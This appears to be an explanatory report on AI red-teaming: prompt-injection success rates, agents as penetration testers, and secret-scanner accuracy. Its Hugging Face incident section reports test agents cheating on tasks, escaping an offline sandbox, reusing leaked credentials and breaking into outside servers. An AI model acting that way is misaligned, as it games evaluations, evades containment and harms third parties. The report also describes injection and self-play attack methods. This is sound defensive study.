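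This is a complete cycle of finding a weakness, repairing it and releasing the fix, which counters the complaint that red-teaming changes nothing. OpenAI's December 2025 post gave no success rates from before or after the update, so it is hard to tell how much the update helped. The company also conceded that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved".

In July 2026, OpenAI followed with *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an attacker model trained through self-play, in which a system improves by competing against versions of itself or other models in training. OpenAI said its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. A test that every new model passes can still catch regressions, but it no longer helps developers find weaknesses.

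### Testing for misuse

Sometimes the user is the attacker, for instance when someone asks a model to write malicious software. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the data company Scale tests for this kind of misuse.

Defenders ask for the same things as criminals, so Scale's graders score each conversation twice. They first rate the request without looking at the answer, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent question look suspicious. They then rate how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. A working network scanner counts as a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

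In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts, and a language model judged the answers. The worst performer, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), gave usable offensive help on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%.

The gap between 44% and 1% is too large for judge error to explain. Differences among the lowest rates are less certain, because 1% of 1,849 is only about 18 answers, and a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers would produce that many by itself. The test also used fixed, single-message prompts. Oathout and colleagues note that attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces, and they recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run code. The single-message results don't measure how the models would perform in that kind of test.

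### What recent system cards report

A system card is a document describing a model and the tests its developer ran before release. Many now include success rates for prompt injection. The table gives some of these rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus models.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
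| Opus 4.5 | Same | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Same | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Same | 15 | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 results, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, also show that attempts are not independent. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 99%. The actual figure was 63%, so attacks probably failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others.

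VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's February 2026 card. The model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a buyer who saw only that result would not have known how it performed with a graphical interface.

By July 2026 attack success rates were much lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on the Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, it could still be vulnerable in about 2% of such situations. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% on Gray Swan's general test is probably the better measure of progress from Opus 4.8, because an outside company designed the test and both models faced 15 attempts.

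OpenAI reports robustness as the share of attacks that fail. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. About 2.9% of indirect attacks therefore succeeded, compared with about 0.01% of direct attacks. Indirect injection also succeeded more often in the 2025 competition. Developers seem to have nearly stopped direct injection, but agents that read email and web pages remain exposed.

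The injection test results of about 3% for GPT-6 Sol and 2% for Opus 5 don't show that GPT-6 Sol is less secure. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four leading developers in 2026 and found that they used different injection tests. These figures also date quickly. Anthropic released a card for Fable 5.2, with its own section on prompt injection, in November 2026 (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. A company should look up the results for the exact model it plans to use, then run its own tests with its own tools and permissions.

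### Fitting the defence to the attacker

There is good evidence that continuous testing makes systems more secure, and not only against the developer's own attacker. Gemini 2.5 became more resistant even with a calendar tool that was absent from its training examples, and attack success rates for Claude fell on a test that Anthropic did not design.

Google's results also show that the improvement can be narrower than it looks. Of the three attack methods, one used strings of random characters, and its success rate with the calendar tool fell from 98.6% to zero after training. The other two used ordinary sentences, and their success rates fell less, from 96.8% to 59.6% and from 100% to 94.6%. Gemini may have learned to recognise gibberish in a calendar invitation far better than a plausible request. Shi and colleagues kept the test conversations separate from the training ones, but they used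 the same three methods to create both sets of attacks, so their figures don't measure how the model would perform against a method not used in training.

Self-play carries a similar risk. An attacker and a defender that train together may become very good at beating each other while both overlook something an outside attacker would try. Nasr and colleagues saw the same risk in their own work and advised developers not to treat the paper's automated attacks as a target.

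Outside benchmarks provide some check. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, and the company says it is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such attacks. But if even one of them is genuine, attacks failed on other benchmarks partly because of which attacks were chosen, and not only because the model was strong.

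The usual safeguard against overfitting in machine learning is to hold back some test data, but for red-teaming it is more important to hold back an attacker. The people who build the defence should never see that attacker's methods or train on its output, and someone else should run it. The organisers of the 2025 competition planned something similar, keeping their benchmark private and refreshing it through new competitions. A held-back attacker becomes less useful as a test each time it is used, because developers learn something about it from every finding they repair, so the company has to replace it from time to time.

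The company with the security assistant could do this fairly cheaply. It would run its automated attacker every night and, twice a year, hire outsiders who had never seen the results. If the attacker's nightly success rate is 1% but the outsiders succeed in a third of their sessions, the company has trained its assistant to resist only the automated attacker. If the outsiders also struggle, given the same goals and a reasonable amount of time, the company can put more trust in the low nightly rate.

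## AI agents as security testers

Outside testers are expensive, so most companies rarely hire them. An AI agent can now do much of their work for the price of the computing power. It needs a scaffold, software that lets a model run commands, read the results and keep track of a long job.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) describe ARTEMIS, a scaffold they built, in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. A supervisor model reads the scope and instructions, writes a task list and assigns the tasks to sub-agents. The agents follow the same cycle of discovery and attack as human testers. When a scan finds something interesting, the supervisor sends a sub-agent to investigate and continues with the other work. At its peak, ARTEMIS had eight sub-agents working at once.

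A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so ARTEMIS regularly summarises its progress, clears the model's input and resumes from the summary. A separate module tries to reproduce each reported flaw and throws out duplicates and mistakes.

The scaffold makes a big difference to an agent's performance. GPT-5 outperformed five of the ten professionals in the study when it ran in ARTEMIS, but only two when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, where it stopped work in under 20 minutes. If an agent finds nothing, the scaffold may be the reason.

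### Agents against professionals on a live network

Lin and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison of AI agents and security professionals on a live network. The target was a large university's computer science network, with about 8,000 machines. The professionals had up to ten hours each, and only the first ten hours of work by ARTEMIS, one of the agents, counted. The agents and professionals all started with student-level access. The scoring rewarded flaws that were serious or technically difficult.

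| Tester | Flaws reported | Share that were real | Rank among the 15 that reported any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked professional | 13 | 100% | 1 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 7 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 11 |
| Lowest-ranked professional | 3 | 100% | 13 |

The paper's summary compares $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. However, the $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional's salary. Both versions still cost much less than the $2,000 that each person in the study received, at about $180 and $590 for ten hours. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the time of the people who watched the agents and checked their reports.

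The professionals found 49 different flaws in total, but none of them found more than 13. Most of the flaws were found by only one or two of them. A single tester, whether human or AI, is therefore likely to miss most of the flaws.

Agents and people also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw behind a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS struggled to operate. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the humans gave up on because their browsers would not load its page. Lin and colleagues later gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. Its main weakness was noticing flaws, since it could usually exploit them once it knew where to look.

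The study has important limits. Its test lasted ten hours, which may favour whoever starts fastest, while most penetration tests last a week or two. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions that they would normally have blocked. With so few testers, the exact ranking could easily have been different. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones are much stronger.

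### The UK institute's hardest network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for attack exercises. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's range based on a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder range with stronger security controls and no planted way in.

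GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI put GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

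If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 would put the true success rate at 78% or higher, with 95% confidence, so luck is a poor explanation. The test conditions matter more. No security team was watching the network, the model's cyber safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the agents extra access at the start. The missing security team probably matters most, because an agent that tries many things quickly may set off alarms on a real network. Turning off the safeguards was reasonable, since the institute wanted to measure what the model could do.

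A cyber range tests whether an agent can find one way into a system, but the system's owner needs to find all of them. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges involving real software and hardware, 39% of hard ones and none in the "Elite" category. If such an agent reported no flaws in a system, that would be weak evidence that the system has no difficult ones.

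Owners can measure this weakness by planting known flaws in a staging copy, running the agent several times and counting how many it finds. This gives a rough detection rate, although planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Few companies could afford to repeat the test this way with human testers.

Agents have also found real security problems outside cyber ranges. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to search a staging version of the institute's research platform for vulnerabilities. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

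### What cheap tests change

At $168 a run, weekly testing would cost about $8,700 a year in computing. The average time between a new flaw appearing and the next test would be three and a half days, compared with six months under annual testing. The cost on a real network could differ, but it would have to be many times higher to rule out monthly tests.

AI agents can also work faster than human experts. AISI estimated that one reverse-engineering task (working out how a program functions without its source code) would take an expert about 12 hours. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 finished it in under 11 minutes.

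Repairing flaws is harder to speed up than finding them. Suppose a company's agents find nine real flaws a week and its staff can fix five. After a year, the company will have a list of about 200 confirmed, unfixed flaws, which would be useful to anyone who stole it. The company would do better to test less often or to work on root causes that each produce many flaws. False reports make the backlog worse because somebody has to check each one.

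Large software makers already face this volume of work. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that major providers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month. Every company that uses this software then has to install the updates.

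The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Many attackers use agent software originally designed for red-teaming. The agency said none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, so ordinary fixes still work if companies make them in time.

Attackers can also use agents more freely, because defenders lose time to false reports while an attacker's agent can move on to the next target. Developers' safeguards offer only limited protection, because people can run open-weight models without them. AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that they might not match the more recent jumps in capability as quickly. After the December result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess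 their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. They escaped the environment and broke into the model repository Hugging Face.

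Nobody told the agents to do this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were trying to cheat by finding the answers to their test tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and agents stuck on these rarely gave up. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI found that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reported that the agents used four accounts on four other services. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's research systems, though OpenAI said its customers'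 data was unaffected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the agents could read 956 stored secrets in those systems.

On 10 July, one agent found fourteen exposed credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that they belonged to accounts that could add material to the platform, then shared them with the other agents. The credentials let the agents act as legitimate users, but the agents also had to exploit flaws in Hugging Face's systems to reach its production servers. If the accounts' owners had revoked the credentials earlier, the agents would have lost an easy first step, but those flaws would have remained.

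OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test, but they let the test continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

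The agents were back on the internet the next day and compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had got out. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, reached real systems during security tests that summer, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). OpenAI described two further incidents at AISI and Irregular, organisations that test its models. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access to make its test realistic, while Irregular had meant to block it but made a configuration error.

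### Making the test safe

The failures in July point to five requirements for tests with capable agents. The table compares them with the measures in OpenAI's technical report and August post.

| Requirement | What happened in July | OpenAI's measures by the end of August |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Agents reached the internet through a shared internal service | Separate virtual machines, with two independent layers of network controls |
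| Revocable credentials | Many test runs had used the same credential | Removed the shared credential from new runs and revoked those the agents held |
| Live monitoring | Monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these tests | Monitoring for all tests in which its more capable models use tools |
| Stop procedure | Staff had let a test continue after an alert in June | For severe alerts, a pause unless staff can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |
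| Notice to third parties | Hugging Face learned the source nine days after the break-in began | Clearer rules on who decides to notify, but no stated deadline |

The 30-minute limit is a clear improvement on the decision in June, but 30 minutes is a long time for an agent. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, which is roughly 290 an hour. At that rate, agents could take about 150 more actions while staff investigated. A safer default is to pause the test before investigating, since a test can usually be restarted with little loss.

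OpenAI went further in a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which said that a central system could now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. At the July rate, a job would take about three actions in that time. Someone must still give the order, and that step failed in June.

Isolation has also needed more work since August. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. By November, it had cut off live internet access for frontier training and was using its strongest models to test the containment continually. These tests need an independent outer barrier, because a model that finds a hole in the containment could otherwise escape through it.

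OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. A better test would use kinds of misbehaviour that the monitors' designers had not seen.

The August plan focused less on credentials than on networks. Each run should have its own credential that expires when the run ends. The team should also remove anything the agents leave behind. On 19 July, agents from a different model regained administrator access to an OpenAI system using material left from earlier runs.

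A company that tests its live network can't fully isolate the agent. In the university study, Lin and colleagues had someone watch every session while a member of the IT department monitored the network. They could stop an agent by ending its program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. No agent left the agreed scope, but the study's models were far less capable than the ones OpenAI tested in July.

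The hospital group from the earlier examples could take similar precautions by running the agent on a separate machine that can reach only the addresses in scope, and by giving it accounts that the group can revoke immediately. The agent is also exposed to prompt injection because it will read files and web pages that outsiders may have written. The network rules would still apply if injected text changed the agent's goal. Before the test, the group should collect emergency contacts for its cloud provider and other suppliers so it can warn them within minutes.

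The rules of engagement should also cover credentials the agent finds. Even checking whether a stranger's password works means logging in to that person's account, so the agent should report such a credential without trying it. The hospital should then tell the owner or the service that issued it.

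## How secret scanners detect credentials, and how often they err

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they found fourteen exposed credentials in a public dataset. Widely used open-source secret scanners such as Gitleaks and TruffleHog are meant to find such credentials before attackers do, so that their owners can revoke them.

### Collecting text and matching known formats

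A scanner first collects text to search. Truffle Security's *Choose your adventure* lists code repositories, chats, wikis, logs and cloud storage among the places the TruffleHog scanner can search. In a repository, the scanner should search the whole history, because a password that a developer deletes remains in earlier versions.

Scanners must unpack or decode some text before they can search it. The open-source scanner *pleno-dlp* opens archives within archives, down to four levels by default. TruffleHog decodes base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters. According to Truffle Security's *secret scanning encoded and archived data*, GitHub's upload check stopped developers from publishing Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys but missed the same keys in base64. Scanners can extract readable strings from many binary files, but they need text recognition to find a password in a screenshot.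 *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compared nine tools, and only one offered text recognition.

Next, the scanner compares the text with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe a string's form, such as the "sk_live" at the start of Stripe's live payment keys. A sample rule in the documentation for pleno-dlp matches "ACME_" followed by 20 capital letters or digits, but only in text that contains one of two keywords. The rule also sets a minimum randomness score and gives a web address where the scanner can check the key.

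### Measuring randomness

Many passwords and keys have no recognisable format, so scanners also look for strings that seem random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the string. The string "aaaa" scores 0. In "password", the letter s makes up 2/8 and six other letters make up 1/8 each, so H = (2/8 × 2) + 6 × (1/8 × 3) = 2.75 bits per character. According to *Rare Not Random*, a post by the creator of Gitleaks, the scanner uses a cutoff of 3.5 for generic secrets, so "password" would fall well below it.

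Entropy measures only how varied the characters are, and harmless strings can be varied too. Git labels each saved version of a project with a hash of 40 hexadecimal digits, which typically scores about 3.7. Basak and colleagues found many of these hashes among the false alarms. In an example they give, "ThisIsAReallyLongString" and a jumble of letters and digits both score about 4.1. Entropy cutoffs can also miss short passwords. Eleven characters can't score above log₂ 11, or 3.46, so a cutoff of 3.5 excludes every password of that length, even a random one.

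The creator of Gitleaks released a scanner called Betterleaks in March 2026. It replaces entropy with a measure based on the tokenizers that prepare text for language models, according to Help Net Security's *Betterleaks*. Ordinary words compress into a few tokens, while random characters need many. In the creator's own test, the filter's recall (the share of real secrets it kept) was 98.6%, compared with 70.4% for entropy, according to AppSec Santa. Its precision (the share of flagged strings that were real secrets) was 57.3%. The test used candidates already picked out of the code, so it doesn't show how many secrets a full scan would find. The filter would probably still miss a password made of ordinary words.

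### Judging context and reporting

The scanner then looks at the surrounding text. A random string in a variable called "client_secret" is more likely to be a credential than one in a file name, and "your-key-here" is probably a placeholder. These checks can be wrong. Basak and colleagues describe a TruffleHog rule for GitLab tokens that looked for 20 to 22 permitted characters near the word "gitlab". It flagged "add-a-file-using-the-", part of the address of a GitLab help page.

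Some scanners also check with the provider whether the secret still works. The final report lists each secret with its file, line and, for a repository, the commit (saved change) that contains it. It should show only the first few characters of each secret, in case someone steals the report.

### Why false alarms outnumber secrets

Secrets are rare, so even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a million candidate strings include 100 secrets, and a scanner catches 90% of the secrets and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless strings. It will report 90 secrets and about 1,000 harmless strings, for a precision of about 8%. To reach 50%, it would have to flag no more than about one harmless string in 11,000. If the same 100 secrets were among only 10,000 candidates, the original scanner would report 90 secrets and about 10 harmless strings, for a precision of 90%.

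*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) ran TruffleHog on about 10 million websites and found about 2 million candidate credentials for 14 services. The services confirmed only 1,748 of them (0.09%) as live. Nearly all the rejected strings came from the pattern for GitHub tokens, which matched any 40 hexadecimal digits, including tracking IDs and file fingerprints. Only 119 of 1.9 million GitHub candidates were live, compared with 186 of 219 for Telegram, whose tokens have a distinctive format. Providers can therefore make leaked keys much easier to find by giving them a distinctive format.

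### Asking whether a secret is live

To verify an AWS key, TruffleHog uses it to send Amazon a request that identifies the key's account without changing anything in it. A success code means the key is live, and a refusal means it isn't. If a network error occurs, the key's status remains unknown.

Verification removes most false alarms. In the tests by Basak and colleagues, it cut TruffleHog's alerts from about 91,000 to 611 and raised its precision from 6% to 90%. It also cut correct alerts from about 5,400 to around 550. Many of the lost alerts were probably for real secrets since revoked, which are less urgent.

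The main drawback of checking a credential is that it contacts outside systems. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, points out that a check leaves log entries at the provider, can trigger security alerts and may reveal a penetration test to the defenders. Before checking strangers' credentials, Demir and colleagues reviewed the code for each check to make sure it would do no harm.

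Many secrets can't be checked this way. If the hospital group's code contains the password to an internal patient database, a scanner outside the network can't try it. Demir and colleagues found 557 types of credential but verified only those for their 14 chosen services. A team that hides every unverified result could miss some of its most sensitive passwords, so it is better to deal with the verified secrets first and then review the rest.

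### Nine tools in 2023

Basak and colleagues ran nine tools on 818 public repositories that contained 4,457 distinct secrets. In the recall figures below, a secret counts as found if the tool reported it at least once in the repository.

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's scanner | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
| Commercial X (vendor anonymous) | 25% | 48% |
| ggshield | 19% | 46% |
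| TruffleHog, without verification | 6% | 52% |
| git-secrets | 5% | 21% |
| Repo-supervisor | 2% | 17% |
| SpectralOps | 1% | 67% |
| Whispers | 1% | 38% |

No tool did well on both measures. SpectralOps had the second-best recall, but it raised about 1.5 million alerts. Results also varied widely between types of secret. TruffleHog, for example, found 98% of the secrets in database and server addresses, compared with 52% overall.

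Gitleaks performed best overall, but the benchmark's creators had used Gitleaks and TruffleHog to build it, so it was unlikely to include secrets that both tools missed. All nine tools have changed since 2023, so the causes of their errors are now more useful to know than their ranking. Overly general patterns and entropy checks caused many false alarms. Tools missed secrets because they had faulty or missing rules or skipped certain file types, such as HTML.

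### When a credential ends in a hyphen

Developers usually test a scanner's rules on a few examples in a standard position, such as between quotation marks. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated credentials from each rule's own pattern, put them in 12 contexts, such as lists and web addresses, and checked whether the right rule detected them.

In Mishra's own scanner, the right rule worked more than 99.7% of the time in ten of the contexts. When the credential ended in a hyphen, the rate fell to 52%. The faulty patterns required a "word boundary" after the credential, which is a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character. The point between a hyphen and a quotation mark isn't a word boundary, because neither is a letter, digit or underscore.

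The 52% is an average over the five rules whose credentials can end in a hyphen. A general randomness check caught another 23% of these credentials but gave them a lower severity, and the scanner missed the remaining 25%. The defect affects few real credentials. It is worst for keys to the email service SendGrid, about one in 64 of which ends in a hyphen and would go unreported. Mishra's first attempt at a repair fixed these cases but broke two of the rules in a different position, which only a further test revealed.

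Gitleaks had a different defect. It missed six of nine credential types when a comma, closing bracket or ampersand immediately followed the credential, as often happens in code and web addresses. TruffleHog had neither defect, but it detected only six of the ten types that Mishra used to compare the tools. One reason is that it looks for an AWS key ID together with its matching secret key, and each test file contained only one credential.

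Mishra's scanner detected all ten credential types, and Gitleaks detected eight or nine, depending on how Mishra generated the credentials. None of the differences between tools was statistically significant. Mishra tested 40 credentials of each type, but each tool found either all 40 or none of each type, so each tool effectively produced only ten results.

The scanners can't be clearly ranked by false alarms either. Mishra's scanner raised the most on artificial test strings but the fewest on real code. Much of its advantage on real code came from Mishra's own repository, where its settings suppress known test strings. In the other three projects, Mishra's scanner raised 10 false alarms, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27.

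### Credentials that appear only at runtime

Some credentials never appear in a repository. Build software may insert them when it prepares a website for release, or a server may send them to the browser. Gorijala examined about 2,000 web assets at one organisation and found that 113 of them sent live credentials to visitors. Claude Opus 4.7 and a manual review identified 194 distinct credentials, which became the benchmark for nine scanners.

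TruffleHog, the best of the conventional scanners, found 36.6% of the credentials, and Gorijala's own tool, SecretSifter, found 77.8%. All nine scanners together missed 43. Claude found 16 of these, and only the manual review found the other 27, which make up 13.9% of all the credentials and which Gorijala describes as a blind spot.

SecretSifter's lead depends heavily on the sample. Nearly half of the benchmark consisted of keys for Microsoft's API gateway and encrypted settings stored next to the key that unlocks them. SecretSifter found all 91 of these, and the other scanners found only four. Gorijala (2026) acknowledges in a companion paper, *SecretSifter*, having developed rules for both types while knowing which credentials this organisation used. On unencrypted text, SecretSifter had no statistically significant lead over the strongest rivals once those rivals had six extra rules.

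It is also unclear what the rival tools' scores measure. Gorijala reports the same hit counts for them in both papers, but says in one that four of the tools had the extra rules and in the other that those four ran with default settings.

### Language models as detectors

A language model can use context that a fixed pattern ignores. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that warns developers before they post a secret in a GitHub or GitLab issue, such as a bug report. The extension uses 761 patterns to find candidates, then passes each candidate and 200 characters of context to CodeBERT, a small language model trained on code and text.

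On the test set, the patterns alone had a precision of 6.8%. Adding the model raised this to 92.5%, with a recall of 92.9%. However, Rahman and colleagues had used the same 761 patterns to build the test set, so a secret that matched none of them couldn't count as a miss. On 178 other repositories, precision was 51%, so about half of the warnings were false. The tool may still be worth the interruptions. In a trial with 50 people, 66% posted a secret they had overlooked when checking their reports by hand, even though they had been told to look for secrets.

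*Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) reports an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.973 for a classifier based on GPT-2, compared with 0.333 for Gitleaks, on the public CredData dataset. The scores are not directly comparable, because the classifier sorted strings into eight classes of credential, with no class for harmless strings, while Gitleaks searched code for credentials.

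*Argus* (2025) describes a system in which language-model agents decide whether a string is a secret by examining the string, then the nearby text, then how the rest of the project uses it. General-purpose agents can make basic mistakes. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) reports that open models flagged `calendar.MONDAY`, a standard Python constant, as a hard-coded secret. The best of those models, Qwen 2.5, is far behind current ones.

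Reading context well may become more important as secrets turn up in new places. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that credentials in add-ons for AI agents can sit in plain-language instructions, which existing detectors don't cover. Using a hosted model as the detector is risky because the text sent to it may contain working credentials. IssueGuard avoids this risk by running on the organisation's own machines.

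### Why the scores can't be ranked together

Results for Gitleaks show how much a score depends on the test:

| Test | Material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basak and colleagues | 818 code repositories | 46% | 88% |
| CredData's benchmark, cited by Biringa and Kul | Code from public repositories | 53% | 24% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Issue reports | 49% | 90% |
| Mishra | Generated credentials of ten types | 100% | 80% or 90% |

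The tests used different versions of Gitleaks and different mixes of secrets. The share of harmless strings also varied, which changes precision even if the scanner works equally well. Scoring methods can differ even on the same dataset. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) also uses CredData, but it scores the exact text the model marks instead of whole lines of code, so its results aren't comparable with line-by-line scores.

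Many of these authors were also testing their own tools. Their results may still be right, but findings that went against the author's interest, such as the hyphen defect in Mishra's scanner, deserve more weight. A company choosing a scanner would learn more by planting test credentials, in varied formats and positions, in copies of its own code, logs and documents, then counting how many each tool finds and how many false alarms it raises.

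### Before a commit, at upload or after publication

| Stage | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before a commit | The secret never leaves the developer's machine | Developers can skip the check |
| At upload | One check covers everyone | It has to be quick, and it sees only the uploaded files |
| After publication | It covers old history and live websites | An attacker may find the secret first |

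The best time to catch a secret is before a developer commits it, because deleting it is then enough. False alarms matter most at this stage, since they interrupt people's work. Basak and colleagues cite a survey in which developers bypassed their scanner's warnings because so many were wrong. A platform can also reject files at upload, before it stores them. Automated build checks usually run later and can stop a release, but by then the secret is on the server and the owner should revoke it.

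Once a secret is published, attackers can search for it with the same scanners. MITRE ATT&CK's *TruffleHog* (2026) lists the tool as able to search repositories, their history and cloud storage for credentials. Basak and colleagues cite research in which attackers started using leaked keys within a minute. Deleting a published secret is therefore not enough, because someone may already have copied it.

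The credentials that Demir and colleagues found had been exposed for 12 months on average. About half disappeared within two weeks after the researchers notified the owners. Of the credentials exposed in JavaScript, 62% appeared only in the compiled files that websites send to browsers, so scanning the source code would have missed them. Owners therefore need to scan the website after each release as well as its source code.

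## Leaked credentials in training data, model hubs and agents

Suppose a researcher at the hospital group types a database password into a notebook to test a query. The researcher publishes the notebook on GitHub for a conference talk, and a crawler copies it into a collection of public code for training models. Other developers filter that collection or mix it with more text, and publish the results as new datasets. The researcher also pastes the same code into a chatbot to fix an error. The chatbot's operator later releases its users' conversations for research, which puts the password in yet another dataset the researcher has never heard of.

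### 7.6 petabytes of public datasets

In 2026, Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, copied every public dataset on Hugging Face, converted tables, archives and binary files into text, and ran its scanner on the result (Ayrey, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*). It found 221,303 distinct live secrets in 187 million files, spread across 6,003 datasets. These datasets make up under 1% of the roughly 815,000 dataset repositories, but they include some of the best-known collections for training open models.

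The researchers tried each secret with the service that issued it. For some, they also read metadata, such as the size of a database, to judge how much was at risk. They did not open records, list files or change anything.

The scan did not finish cleanly on about 145,000 of the repositories. It covered only datasets, leaving out Hugging Face's models and apps, as well as its new storage buckets, where Truffle Security has since found many more keys. It also could not count secrets that an outsider can't check. Outsiders cannot scan the training data for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama because the developers keep it private.

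| Type of secret | Live | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers' keys | 11,496 | Run models at the owner's expense |
| Database logins | 8,594 | Open hosted databases |
| Google Cloud service accounts | 8,557 | Act inside 3,811 cloud projects |
| Mailgun keys and Slack tokens | 5,885 | Send email or use a company's chat |
| AWS keys | 3,343 | List storage buckets, in 907 cases |
| Hugging Face tokens | 787 | Change models or datasets, in 237 cases |
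| GitHub tokens | 349 | Change code, in 223 cases |
| Docker Hub tokens | 318 | Upload container images |

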